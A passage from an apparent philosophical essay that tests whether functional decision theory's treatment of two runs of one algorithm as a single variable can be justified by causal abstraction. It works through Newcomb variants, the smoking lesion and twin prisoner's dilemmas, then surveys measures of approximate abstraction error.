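If a modeller may choose the allowed interventions, a causal decision theorist can use the same freedom. Let F equal A, as in the first of the four maps, and let the only allowed interventions on the devices be A ← 0 and A ← 1. Now consider a different high-level model, H′:

F = f(x), B = f(x), W = 1,000,000·B + 1,000·(1 − F)

In H′ the box depends on the question directly, and setting F does not affect it. Setting A to 0 when f(x) is 1 gives a full box and 1,001,000 dollars in L, and setting F to 0 gives the same in H′. The other cases match too, so H′ is also a τ-abstraction of L. The two models predict different payoffs for the same high-level interventions:

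| | H, F ← 1 | H, F ← 0 | H′, F ← 1 | H′, F ← 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| f(x) = 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

An agent that uses H takes one box, and an agent that uses H′ takes both. Each model is exactly right about the interventions it covers. No single model with this map can cover both sets of interventions, because A ← 0 and (A, P) ← (0, 0) would both translate into F ← 0 but have different effects.

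The stricter definitions don't favor either two-valued model. Neither model is a strong τ-abstraction under Beckers and Halpern's definition. H′ fails because setting the predictor's device translates into "do nothing" but still changes the box. Both models are constructive abstractions under the 2025 definition in *Causal Abstraction*. H′ qualifies because a modeller can put P in the group of variables that the high-level model leaves out, so interventions on P have no translation.

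A defender of functional decision theory can use the derivation to show that a single variable for two separate runs can be well defined, which answers the suspicion that such a variable is incoherent. But the derivation does not show that an agent should use that variable, since the rival variable is equally well defined.

### Two clocks and a lesion

The conditions F satisfies are also very easy to meet. Suppose a church clock in Lisbon and a factory clock in Dublin, made by different firms with different mechanisms, both keep perfect time. At noon, the church clock starts a bell and the factory clock stops a machine. Let C₁ and C₂ be 0 before noon and 1 afterwards.

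We can merge C₁ and C₂ into one variable, K, just as we merged A and P. If the only allowed interventions set both clocks to the same time, or if K has no value when the clocks disagree, the merged model passes every test that H passed. It predicts that setting K to 1 starts the bell and stops the machine, which is correct if two people move both clocks together. But moving only the church clock in Lisbon would not stop the machine in Dublin.

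The conditions do not detect a shared algorithm. One could defend F by saying that both clocks run the same algorithm, since both count the time that has passed. But the merged model still passes if we replace the factory clock with a radio receiver that stops the machine when it picks up a noon signal. The receiver counts nothing, yet it still agrees with the church clock. Any two variables can be merged in this way if they always agree when nobody interferes and do not depend on anything they jointly affect.

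The smoking lesion is a more awkward case for functional decision theory. Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, and nobody else smokes or gets cancer. The lesion causes both, and smoking is harmless. If we merge "has the lesion" and "smokes" into one variable and leave mismatches undefined, we again get a constructive abstraction in the 2025 sense. Setting the merged variable to 0 prevents cancer, so an agent that treats its choice as setting this variable will not smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the agent should smoke, so they need a reason to exclude mismatched states of the two devices that does not also exclude a smoker without the lesion.

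The physical distance between the two runs is not an objection to F. A variable in a structural causal model has no location unless the modeller adds one, and none of the definitions refers to location or distance. The verdicts would be the same whether the two devices were on one desk or, like Yudkowsky's calculators, on different planets. Distance matters only indirectly, because it makes it harder for any one event to set both devices and easier for something to disturb only one of them.

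### Copied code

One reason to treat the devices together might be that they have a common physical origin. Suppose a programmer wrote f in a file and copied it to both devices. If K now stands for the program in that file, then A = K(x) and P = K(x). Replacing the program before copying it changes both printouts. This is an ordinary physical intervention on a common cause, so it doesn't require merging the two runs into one variable.

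For some people this is clearly the right intervention to consider. A programmer deciding what to put in the file should choose a program that takes one box, because it will earn $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Sjölander evaluates decision theories from a similar position, by imagining an intervention that enforces one theory on a whole population, for instance through education or policy, and comparing how well the population does under each theory. This comparison is appropriate for someone who can enforce a rule on a whole population, because they should count its effects on all the members.

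The agent, however, chooses after the copying. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show how much depends on this. They consider a prisoner's dilemma between twins, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The twins have identical source code, which compiles into the same policy for each. In the graphs that MacDermott and colleagues use, the policy has a node of its own, and they point out that "intervening on your policy" can mean two things:

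- changing the physical result of compiling your own copy, which leaves the twin alone;
- changing how the source code compiles in all cases, which changes the twin's policy as well.

On the physical reading, the source code is a common cause that explains why the policies agree, while on the other reading an arrow runs from one player's policy to the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues argue that a causal model must specify how to intervene on each variable and how to measure it. Most decision problems make this obvious, but the twins' problem does not. The shared source code is present on both readings, so we cannot use it to determine which one describes a choice.

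The answer also depends on how the predictor works. MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the agent's policy to the way the prediction is made. In that graph, changing the policy changes the prediction by ordinary causation, so the physical and logical readings agree. The two devices are a harder case because the predictor's device runs its own copy of the algorithm rather than examining the agent's device.

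A common physical cause also does not distinguish the devices from the lesion, because the file causes both printouts just as the lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer. If a common cause were enough to justify a joint intervention, the smoker should abstain. A defender could require that the cause work by copying a program, but this would exclude a predictor whose programmers wrote f independently, and functional decision theory is supposed to cover that predictor too.

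The forum post *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* makes the most direct attempt to base a joint choice on abstraction, and it runs into the same difficulty. Under its test, which differs from the ones above, an abstraction is valid if the low-level details of separate components are independent once we know their high-level variables. For example, astronomers can treat distant stars as points because, once they know each star's mass, position and momentum, knowing how plasma churns in one star doesn't help them predict the plasma in another.

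When two agents run from the same source code, summarising only one of them as "something that maximises this objective" discards the details of its calculation. The other agent's calculation has the same details, so the two agents are not independent given the summary. The post concludes that the boundary has to go around both agents together.

This test handles the clocks better than causal abstraction does. The post's author explains in the comments that two structures can match by chance, as two dice sometimes do, without spoiling the abstraction, but a systematic correlation between them would spoil it. The gears of the church clock carry no information about the circuits of the factory clock, so the test gives no reason to merge them.

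The payoff depends only on the agents' outputs, so it is unclear why an agent should care about correlations between the details of their calculations. The author calls it "kind of embarrassing" not to know why this kind of validity matters. The author also considers two agents that came to compute the same function through convergent evolution, with no correlation between their structures, and defers to another writer's argument about such cases. That argument holds that decision theory should be concerned with agents whose behaviour is correlated for a reason, and not necessarily with agents that just happen to have the same code. On that view, a joint choice may not extend to a predictor whose programmers wrote f independently. Because the test concerns what one component reveals about another, it does not establish what intervening on either would do.

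### The agent's inability to set one run alone

Another reason to merge the two runs is that the agent cannot make their outputs differ. Beckers and Halpern suggest that the allowed interventions might be those on variables "under our control". An agent that decides by running f cannot make its device print 0 while f(x) is 1. If the device prints 0 without a fault, then f(x) is 0 and the predictor's device also prints 0.

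Yudkowsky and Soares's functional agent, Fiona, reasons this way. Even when she is quite sure that the box is full, she thinks that for her to take both boxes, her decision algorithm would have to return "two boxes", and she then imagines a world in which the box is probably empty. The essay *notes on can you control the past* argues that such reasoning seems strange because people mistakenly take "you" to mean a single physical run of the algorithm.

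The premise is correct, but it rules out too many interventions. If f(x) is 1, both devices print 1 unless something overrides them, so the agent can bring about neither (0, 1) nor (0, 0). Both interventions delete equations that hold whenever the devices work. If the allowed interventions are those a working agent can carry out, only the empty intervention remains, which leaves no interventions to compare.

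A defender can appeal to what the agent knows, but the same reasoning applies to the perfect version of the smoking lesion. Before the agent has finished deciding, it doesn't know f(x), so as far as it can tell, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both possible and a mismatch is not. This picks out the right pair of states. Similarly, as far as the person in the smoking lesion can tell, either they have the lesion and will smoke, or they don't and won't. Evidential decision theorists recommend considering only the combinations that may turn out to be actual, and Yudkowsky and Soares reject their advice in this case.

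Whether an intervention is impossible also depends on who is intervening. A technician with access to only one device can set A alone and will want a model that covers that intervention. MacDermott and colleagues describe how an experimenter could, in principle, measure the quantity that causal decision theorists use, by finding agents similar to the one in question, assigning each an action at random, and recording the results. The assignment has to come from outside the system, so that no predictor could have foreseen it.

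In the two-device example, such a trial sets A and leaves P alone. Agents told to take both boxes would get $1,000 more on average. A different trial could assign each agent a program at random and copy it to the predictor's device before the prediction. Agents whose programs take one box would then get $999,000 more. Both trials are possible and both results are correct. The first measures the effect of intervening on a single instance, and the second measures the effect of choosing a program for both devices. To decide which trial should guide an agent, we have to know which of these interventions its deliberation resembles. We cannot determine this from the agent's lack of access to the other device.

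### The logical tie

The remaining reason for merging the two runs is that f(x) has only one value, so two correct runs of f on the same input logically must agree. This holds even if the predictor's programmers wrote f independently. No theorem connects smoking with a lesion, so this reason distinguishes the smoking case from the prediction case, which a common cause and the agent's knowledge both fail to do. Of the three reasons, only this one separates the cases the way Yudkowsky and Soares want.

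Several writers build this tie into their graphs. In one version of the twins' graph, one policy affects the other. MacDermott and colleagues call this version a "logical-causal" model because the intervention is on an abstract logical variable. The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* uses a "logical do-operator" for the same purpose. Its example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay later. Rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1.

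The agent in that example sets a node called "Does my algorithm pay?", which determines both the prediction and the later act. Setting it to "yes" gives a total of 999, and setting it to "no" gives 0. If the intervention changes only the later act, after the driver has rescued the traveller, refusing to pay raises the total from 999 to 1,000. As with the two devices, the advice depends on whether the intervention covers one event or both.

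It is logically possible to change the output of one run without changing the other, since a jammed device can print something other than f(x). The tie between the two outputs rules out a mismatch only if imagining a different choice means imagining a different value of f(x) while both machines work correctly. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full statement of functional decision theory would need a theory of such logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to be tied.

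## Runs that receive different inputs or affect one another

So far both devices have received the same input, and neither has affected the other. Neither is true in a version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher (2006). In this version both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. The predictor puts it there if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it, would leave the 1,000 dollars behind.

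To adapt the two devices, let f take one of two inputs, "full" or "empty". It returns 1 for taking only the predictor's box and 0 for taking both. The predictor's device computes f(full) and fills the box accordingly, and the agent's device then computes f on what it sees:

P = f(full)

B = P

A = f(full) if B = 1, and f(empty) if B = 0

W = 1,000,000·B + 1,000·(1 − A)

The question x has gone, and a context is now the program that both devices hold. There are four possible programs:

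| f(full) | f(empty) | P | Box | A | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | full | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | full | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | empty | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | empty | 0 | 1,000 |

With the program in the third row, A and P differ even though both devices work and nobody has interfered. The derivation for the opaque box relied on this never happening.

### A merged variable that affects itself

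Suppose we merge A and P into one variable F, as before. According to *Causal Abstraction*, a merged variable depends on whatever its members depended on and determines whatever they determined. P determines the box, B, and A depends on B, so F affects B and B affects F, although the detailed model has no loop. The paper warns that its operations "generally create cycles among variables, even from initially acyclic models".

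If F has only two values, the merged equations are F = f(B) and B = F. We can look for states that satisfy both:

| f(full) | f(empty) | States that satisfy both equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | F = 1, box full |
| 1 | 0 | F = 1, box full; or F = 0, box empty |
| 0 | 1 | none |
| 0 | 0 | F = 0, box empty |

The detailed model has exactly one state for every program. In the second row, this model rules out the empty box because the predictor's device computes f(full) and never f(empty), a fact that the merged model omits. In the third row, a full box would require F = 1, but f returns 0 when the box is full, and an empty box leads to a similar contradiction.

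This model doesn't satisfy any of the definitions. Beckers and Halpern exclude loops only to simplify the exposition, but they still need the equations to have exactly one solution. Rubenstein and colleagues allow loops only if, with probability 1, there is one solution under every allowed intervention. *Causal Abstraction* permits any number of solutions, including none, but requires the solutions of the two models to correspond, which they don't here.

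The loop alone does not cause the problem. If F is the pair (P, A), the box and F still affect each other, but the equations have one solution for each program because P does not depend on the box. That model matches the detailed one exactly, but it only lists the two printouts again.

A loop can also summarise well a process that settles down over time, the case Rubenstein and colleagues analyse. The equations F = f(B) and B = F would describe a predictor that kept adjusting the box to the agent's latest choice until nothing changed. With the third program, such a predictor would fill and empty the box forever. Our predictor acts once and our agent looks once, so there is no such process to summarise.

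Careless statements of the problem cause the same trouble. In some versions, the predictor fills the box if it predicts that the agent will take one box, with no mention of what the agent sees. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent who takes one box only when the million is absent then falsifies every prediction. They add that such an agent also contradicts the bare statistical claim that the predictor is usually right, so the fault is not specifically causal. One earlier author banned agents of this kind. MacDermott and colleagues instead make accurate predictions depend on the agent's rule for responding to what it sees, and predicting the response to a full box is a special case of this.

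### An output with no fixed group

Since f has two inputs, we could try two high-level variables, F_full for f(full) and F_empty for f(empty). P belongs with F_full. A belongs with F_full if the box is full and with F_empty if it is empty. But a constructive abstraction assigns each low-level variable to one group in advance, and either assignment of A gives wrong answers.

Suppose first that A joins P in the group for F_full, and that both devices hold the program that always returns 1. Setting F_full to 0 then means setting both printouts to 0, so the box is empty, the agent takes both boxes, and the payoff is 1,000. If only f(full) had changed, the agent would have seen an empty box, taken it alone and received nothing. The payoffs differ because the intervention also overrides the agent's answer to an empty box. This grouping also leaves F_empty with no low-level variable, which the definition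 forbids.

Now suppose that A forms the group for F_empty, with the same program. Setting F_empty to 0 makes the agent take both boxes while the predictor's box is full, so it receives 1,001,000. A program that differed only in its answer to an empty box would receive 1,000,000, because an agent looking at a full box never uses that answer.

The phrase "f(full), wherever it runs" also refers to different events depending on the value of f(full). Both devices run f on "full" if the value is 1, but only the predictor's device does if it is 0, because the agent then sees an empty box. When the box is full, neither device runs f on "empty", so no printout shows f(empty) and τ cannot calculate F_empty.

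### One variable for each input

These problems disappear if we describe the devices in more detail. Suppose each device stores f as a table, with one memory cell for its answer to each input. The agent's cells are A_full and A_empty, and the predictor's are P_full and P_empty. The predictor's device prints what is in P_full. The agent's device looks at the box and prints what is in the matching cell. We can then group the cells by input:

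| High-level variable | Low-level variables |
|---|---|
| F_full | A_full, P_full |
| F_empty | A_empty, P_empty |
| B, A, W | each its own counterpart |
| left out | P |

The cells hold their contents before anyone fills the box, so their grouping does not depend on what happens later. The high-level equations are B = F_full, A = F_full if the box is full and F_empty if it is empty, and W as before. The graph has no loop:

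```
F_full ──────→ B ──────→ W
   │           │         ↑
   │           ↓         │
   └─────────→ A ────────┘
               ↑
F_empty ───────┘
```

If F_full and F_empty each have no value when their two cells differ, this model is a constructive abstraction in the 2025 sense, for the same reason as in the opaque-box case.

Yudkowsky and Soares already use this structure. In their graph for the transparent boxes, the agent's act depends on the prediction and on the outputs for "full" and "empty". The prediction determines which output controls the act. An agent that sees a full box intervenes on F_full and compares its possible settings, and an agent that sees an empty box does the same with F_empty.

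Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. If q is the probability that the agent would take both boxes on seeing an empty one, an agent looking at a full box calculates:

- F_full ← 1: 990,000 + 10·q
- F_full ← 0: 10,010 + 990·q

The agent therefore takes one box. The second figure is low because when the agent supposes that f(full) is 0, it also supposes that the box would probably be empty, although it can see that the box is full. If it kept the box full in its calculation, taking both boxes would be worth 1,001,000 and taking one would be worth 1,000,000.

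Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think it is rational to take both boxes, as causal and evidential decision theory recommend. They reply that followers of either theory would commit in advance to taking one box if they could, and that an evidential agent would even pay for a blindfold. They also argue that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people think the traveller should pay. These are good reasons to want a program with f(full) = 1 before the predictor acts, but weaker reasons for an agent that already sees the million to take one box, unless it should treat its choice as a choice of program.

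### The cost of many inputs

A function with n possible inputs needs n variables, and if it has two possible outputs, there are 2ⁿ possible programs. An agent that sees ten lamps, each on or off, has 1,024 possible inputs and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ possible programs. If it varies only its answer to the input it has received, it compares two options, but its model must still include the effect of each of the other 1,023 answers on the outcome.

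Yudkowsky and Soares define their theory in this one-answer form. In a footnote, however, they say they prefer a version that compares whole policies, meaning complete tables of answers, and that the difference matters in some problems with several agents. For the transparent boxes the two versions agree. The expected payoffs with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time are:

| f(full) | f(empty) | Expected payoff |
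|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 990,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 990,010 |
| 0 | 1 | 10,010 |
| 0 | 0 | 11,000 |

The best policy is to take one box when it is full and both when it is empty. An agent that chose its two answers separately would arrive at the same policy.

A more serious problem is that most programs do not store a separate answer for each input. Suppose each device stores a single number t and returns 1 if the predictor's box contains at least t dollars, and 0 otherwise. If t is 0, it always returns 1. If t is 500,000, it returns 1 only for a full box, and if t is 2,000,000, it always returns 0. F_full and F_empty both depend on the same memory cell, so they cannot have separate groups. No value of t makes f(full) 0 and f(empty) 1, so in a device with t = 0, changing the answer for a full box also changes the answer for an empty one.

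*Causal Abstraction* describes an operation that changes a function's value at one input and leaves its other values alone. These operations obey the two laws for settings of variables, and the paper notes that every intervention algebra can be represented this way. So it is always coherent to treat a function's answers as separate variables. For the table, the operation rewrites one cell, but for the threshold device it can produce a function that no threshold computes, and the modeller then has to imagine a different kind of device.

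### Decision rules as variables

We can avoid having many variables by treating the whole table as one variable. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) does this with mechanised graphs, which give every ordinary variable an extra parent, called its mechanism, that determines how the variable responds to its other causes. A decision's mechanism is its decision rule. Arrows can run into a decision rule from other mechanisms, because players usually choose their rules based on how the game works and what rules the other players follow.

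Loops can occur again at this level, since two players may each adapt their decision rule to the other's. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) allows such loops by relying on a result that the usual graphical test of independence remains valid in graphs that contain them. It also allows several decision rules to be acceptable responses to the same circumstances, so the other mechanisms need not determine a player's rule uniquely.

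MacDermott and colleagues apply mechanised graphs to decisions by a single agent. In the transparent-box problem, the agent's rule R is the pair (F_full, F_empty), which can take four values. Arrows run from R to the agent's decision and to the mechanism behind the prediction. The prediction affects the decision through what the agent sees. There is no loop, because the prediction depends on the rule and not on the decision.

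If D is the agent's decision and U its utility, they define the two theories as follows:

- causal decision theory: choose the d that maximises E[U | do(D = d), what the agent observes]
- functional decision theory: choose the r that maximises E[U | do(R = r)], in a logical-causal model

The second formula differs from the first in two ways. It selects a rule without conditioning on the agent's observations, which MacDermott and colleagues call being updateless. It also uses a logical notion of causation, under which an intervention on one agent's rule changes every rule compiled from the same code. They vary these features separately, and include evidential theories, which condition on a decision or rule instead of intervening on it. This gives six theories:

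| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| functional, but conditioning on observations | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

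Updateless theories give a different answer from the others in the transparent boxes problem, whatever notion of causation they use. In the twins' prisoner's dilemma, it is the causal theories that differ from the rest, so selecting a rule is not enough to make a causal theorist cooperate.

In a physical model, the twins' shared source code is only a common cause of their two rules, so intervening on the agent's rule cuts the arrow from the code to that rule and leaves the twin's rule unchanged. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a rule of defecting then earns 1,000 dollars more than a rule of cooperating, whatever the twin does. The twin's rule is downstream of the agent's only in the logical-causal model, and nobody has a theory of how to establish such a model from observation and experiment.

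The updateless causal theorist takes one box in the table because, in MacDermott and colleagues' graphs, the agent's own rule affects the prediction. Our predictor, however, has its own copy of f, like a twin. If both devices hold the program that takes one box when it is full, a physical intervention on the agent's rule can change A_full to 0 while P_full stays at 1. The predictor still fills the box, and the agent takes both and gets 1,001,000 dollars. So giving each input its own variable removes the loop but does not justify putting A_full and P_full in the same group.

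An updateless evidential agent does not need that grouping. It treats the two devices' rules as separate variables that it expects to match, and judges a rule by how well it would expect to do if it learned that it had that rule. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, because it needs only ordinary probabilities and seems to differ only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined. Their example is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call "badly confused" and recommend abandoning.

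## Measuring how far an abstraction is from exact

Yudkowsky and Soares assume a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, and any real device fails occasionally. A single fault makes a two-valued F inexact, even if only the joint interventions and the empty one are allowed. Suppose f(x) is 0, but the predictor's device misfires and prints 1. The box is full, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If F equals A, then F is 0 in this run. If somebody instead sets both printouts to 0 in the same context, F is still 0, but the box is empty and the payoff is $1,000.

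Setting F to the value it already had changes the outcome here. This violates composition, so no high-level structural model can predict both cases correctly. The other three total maps with two values fail in the same way. A partial map fails because the devices now sometimes disagree when nobody interferes, which leaves F without a value.

Exact abstractions are also rare in science. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern discuss a climate model that Chalupka and colleagues derived from wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across the equatorial Pacific. The model reduces each large grid of measurements to one variable, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. It is informative, but its predictions only approximate the actual temperatures. The ideal gas law is also inaccurate for real gases but extremely useful. *Jointly Learning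 Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) notes that abstractions "rarely guarantee perfect commutativity". Researchers have therefore defined several measures of the difference between the high-level states that the two routes produce.

### The largest error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern start with a distance d_H between high-level states, which the modeller chooses. In the notation used earlier for τ-abstraction, the distance between the two models is

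d(L, H) = min over τ_U of [ max over i and u of d_H( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)) ) ]

This is the largest difference, over all allowed interventions i and low-level contexts u, between the summarised result of the detailed model and the prediction of the simpler one. The minimum means that the modeller may choose the most favourable way to match the two models' contexts. H is an α-approximate abstraction of L if the distance is at most α. A 0-approximate abstraction is the same as an exact τ-abstraction.

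The choice of d_H depends on the application. In one example, a researcher who doesn't care about predictions of gender gives the gender variable a weight of 0. An error of 0 then no longer guarantees an exact abstraction, because the models can differ on gender without affecting the error.

For the two devices, we can measure distance by the difference in payoff. Let H be the merged model, in which F determines the box, and let F = A and f(x) = 0. Suppose the allowed interventions are the joint ones and those that set A alone. The intervention A ← 1 leaves the predictor's printout at 0, so the agent takes one empty box and gets nothing. In H, this intervention becomes F ← 1, and the predicted payoff is $1,000,000. The other allowed interventions produce no error, so the worst-case error is $1,000,000. This figure does not depend on how often people set A alone, but it falls to 0 if the modeller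 removes A ← 1 from the allowed set.

### Adding probabilities

When the contexts have probabilities, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern replace the maximum over contexts with an average, but they keep the maximum over interventions. Suppose the context also determines whether the predictor's device misfires, which it does 1 per cent of the time. If nobody intervenes and f(x) is 0, the payoff is $1,001,000 in those cases and H predicts $1,000, so the expected error is

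0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

A joint intervention overrides the fault and produces no error, so the overall distance is also 10,000 if only joint interventions and the empty intervention are allowed.

A small chance of a large error can have the same average as a small error that always occurs. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern therefore also define a version that measures the probability of an error of at least β. With β = 500,000, the misfiring device scores 0.01, while a model that was always wrong by 10,000 would score 0.

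They also introduce a probability distribution for ambiguous manipulations, where many low-level interventions could carry out the same high-level one. Someone who sets a room to 70°F could in principle superheat one corner and freeze the rest, but a heater with a fan almost never does this. The intervention distribution gives the probability of each low-level intervention, given the high-level intervention it carries out. To compute the error, they average over these low-level interventions and over contexts, then take the maximum over high-level interventions.

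Suppose people who set F use a joint intervention 90 per cent of the time and set A alone the other 10 per cent. With f(x) = 0 and no misfires, the expected error is 100,000 for F ← 1 and 0 for F ← 0, so the overall error is 100,000. The definition requires every allowed low-level intervention to have a positive probability under the high-level intervention it translates into. A modeller who wants to ignore A ← 1 completely must therefore remove it from the allowed set, where readers can see the omission. But the modeller can still give it a probability of one in a billion.

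### Choosing what to average

Geiger and colleagues define a more general measure in *Causal Abstraction*. If L_i is the state that L reaches after intervention i, it is

S over i ∼ P of [ Sim( τ(L_i), H_ω(i) ) ]

The modeller chooses three things:

- Sim, a function that compares two high-level states;
- P, a probability distribution over the interventions that have a translation;
- S, a statistic that reduces the comparisons to one number, such as their average or their maximum.

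If Sim is a distance and S is the maximum, this gives a worst-case error like the one above. Interchange intervention accuracy is another special case, in which Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and S is the average. Geiger and colleagues call H an approximate abstraction if the number is above some cutoff. This definition works when Sim measures similarity, but when Sim measures distance, the number has to be below the cutoff.

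They illustrate the measure with addition. The low-level model adds any two whole numbers, the high-level model adds only multiples of ten, and τ rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. Given 17 and 25, the low-level model returns 42, which rounds to 40. The high-level model receives 10 and 20 and returns 30. This is 10 too low because rounding the inputs discarded the 7 and the 5, which add up to more than ten. Given 12 and 25, the low-level model returns 37, which rounds to 30, and the high-level model also returns 30.

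The error is therefore 10 when the units digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. There are 100 possible pairs of units digits, and 45 of them produce a carry. If all pairs are equally likely, the expected error is

0.45 × 10 = 4.5

The paper uses a symbol for rounding that usually means "remainder after division by ten", but the expected error is 4.5 with either meaning.

The same two models can receive very different scores depending on the statistic and the inputs. The maximum error is 10 and the median is 0. The average error is 10 if the numbers are prices that all end in 9, because every sum has a carry, and 0 if they all end in digits from 0 to 4, because no sum does.

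The choice of P can also exclude interventions inside the system. LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's decision, fits a simple model that imitates the classifier on inputs close to the one in question. Geiger and colleagues show that LIME's score for how well the simple model fits is a special case of their measure in which P covers only those inputs. Because the score involves no intervention inside the classifier, it can't distinguish two classifiers that give the same outputs through different internal processes. They argue that the right measure depends on the use. For safety, an account of a system may need to be perfectly faithful on some inputs, while errors on others matter less.

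### How errors add up

Modellers often simplify in stages and want to check each new model against the previous one instead of the most detailed one. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, give an example in which a common measure of abstraction error makes this unsafe. In their example, two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and the next removes the influence of the first.

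Rischel and Weichwald compare what the models predict when both machines are set to 100. The two abstraction steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39 by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one probability distribution differs from another. The combined error is 1.52, which is more than the sum of the two, 0.61. The original model predicts a temperature above the lowest value in 39 per cent of cases. The final model predicts this in about 1.2 per cent of cases according to the paper's formulas, although its text gives 0.01 per cent. Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the combined error can be arbitrarily large even when the error of each step is arbitrarily small.

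Their own measure avoids this. The modeller has to specify an intervention kernel, which gives, for each high-level setting s, a probability distribution K(s) over the low-level settings that carry it out. This is similar to the micro-realisation that Zhu and colleagues ask for. The error of the abstraction is then

error = max over s of d( H[s], τ(L[K(s)]) )

where s ranges over all settings of all sets of high-level variables, including the empty setting. H[s] is the distribution that the high-level model predicts, and τ(L[K(s)]) is the distribution that results from carrying out the setting in the detailed model and summarising.

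The distance d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions. If a fair coin toss decides which distribution an outcome is drawn from, the distance is the square root of the information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the toss. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome.

Rischel and Weichwald prove that if one abstraction leads from M to M′ and another from M′ to M″, then

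error(M to M″) ≤ error(M to M′) + error(M′ to M″)

For the air conditioners, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and their combined error is 0.37, which is within the bound of 0.42. The bound also applies to the two devices, since each printout summarises many transistors. If the step from transistors to A and P has an error of 0.01, and the step from A and P to F has an error of 0.23, the whole abstraction has an error of at most 0.24.

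Errors measured by a distance that the modeller chooses need not add up in this way. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern prove that an exact abstraction followed by an approximation with error α has an error of at most α. If the approximation comes first, the bound is kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ multiplies the difference between the two low-level models' results. For example, 19 and 20 differ by 1 but round down to the tens 10 and 20, so an adding machine that is wrong by 1 can produce a rounded answer that is wrong by 10.

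Rischel and Weichwald prefer their measure partly because it requires no choice of distance between outcomes. A modeller who has just invented the high-level variables may not know how much an error in each of them matters. But without such a distance, the measure doesn't reflect the stakes. When 90 per cent of interventions are joint, 10 per cent set A alone, and f(x) = 0, the measure gives F ← 1 a value of about 0.23, whether the opaque box holds a million dollars or ten.

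### What an average can hide

Now apply the general measure to the two devices, with the difference in payoff for Sim and the average for S. Let f(x) be 0 and let neither device misfire. Suppose 90 per cent of interventions are joint and 10 per cent set A alone, with the values 0 and 1 equally likely in each case. H is wrong only about A ← 1, which makes up 5 per cent of all interventions, so the expected error is

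0.10 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 50,000

The worst-case error is still 1,000,000. The expected error is the same if f(x) is 1, because H is then wrong only about A ← 0.

An error of 50,000 may seem acceptable when $1,000,000 is at stake. But the rival model H′, in which the box depends on the question directly and setting F doesn't affect it, can get the same score. H′ is right whenever somebody sets A alone, and it is wrong by 1,000,000 about half of the joint interventions. The table shows the expected error of both models for different choices of P:

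| Interventions that set A alone | Expected error of H | Expected error of H′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 500,000 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 450,000 |
| 50% | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 90% | 450,000 | 50,000 |
| 100% | 500,000 | 0 |

The devices and their equations are the same in every row. H scores well when P contains few single-instance interventions, and H′ scores well when P contains many. A good score for H therefore can't justify leaving out single-instance interventions, because H gets that score only if the modeller has already given them little weight.

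Choosing P by counting how often each kind of intervention happens would probably favour H′, because technicians usually repair one device at a time and hardly anybody intervenes on two distant machines at once. A functional decision theorist would reasonably object that making a choice is different from repairing a device. This objection is about what a choice is, so counting repairs cannot confirm or refute it.

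Rischel and Weichwald suggest that when we know what a model is for, we can judge it directly by the actions it recommends. This is difficult in Newcomb's problem, even though the only task is to choose between one box and two. H recommends one box and H′ recommends two, but to grade these recommendations we have to know what the agent would have got by acting otherwise, and the two models differ on that.

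*Approximate Causal Abstraction* proves that if τ assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, an approximate abstraction is always an exact abstraction of some other low-level model with the same variables but different equations. For H, we can get such a model by replacing P = f(x) with P = A. In that model, the predictor's device copies its digit from the agent's device, so setting A alone also changes the box. Using H to predict the effects of single-instance interventions therefore means treating the two devices as if a wire connected them.

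### Is a 99 per cent predictor an instance of f?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is "not literally implementing the same decision function" as the agent but contains an accurate representation of that function, f, so the agent has a kind of twin in the predictor's mind. They hold that an imperfect representation weakens the dependence between prediction and action but does not remove it, and they compare this to two calculators, one of which a cosmic ray might strike. By contrast, they call the link between smoking and cancer in the lesion problem merely statistical.

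A record of 99 per cent accuracy is compatible with very different predictors. Consider three:

- A noisy copy runs f on the right question, but a random fault reverses its output 1 per cent of the time.
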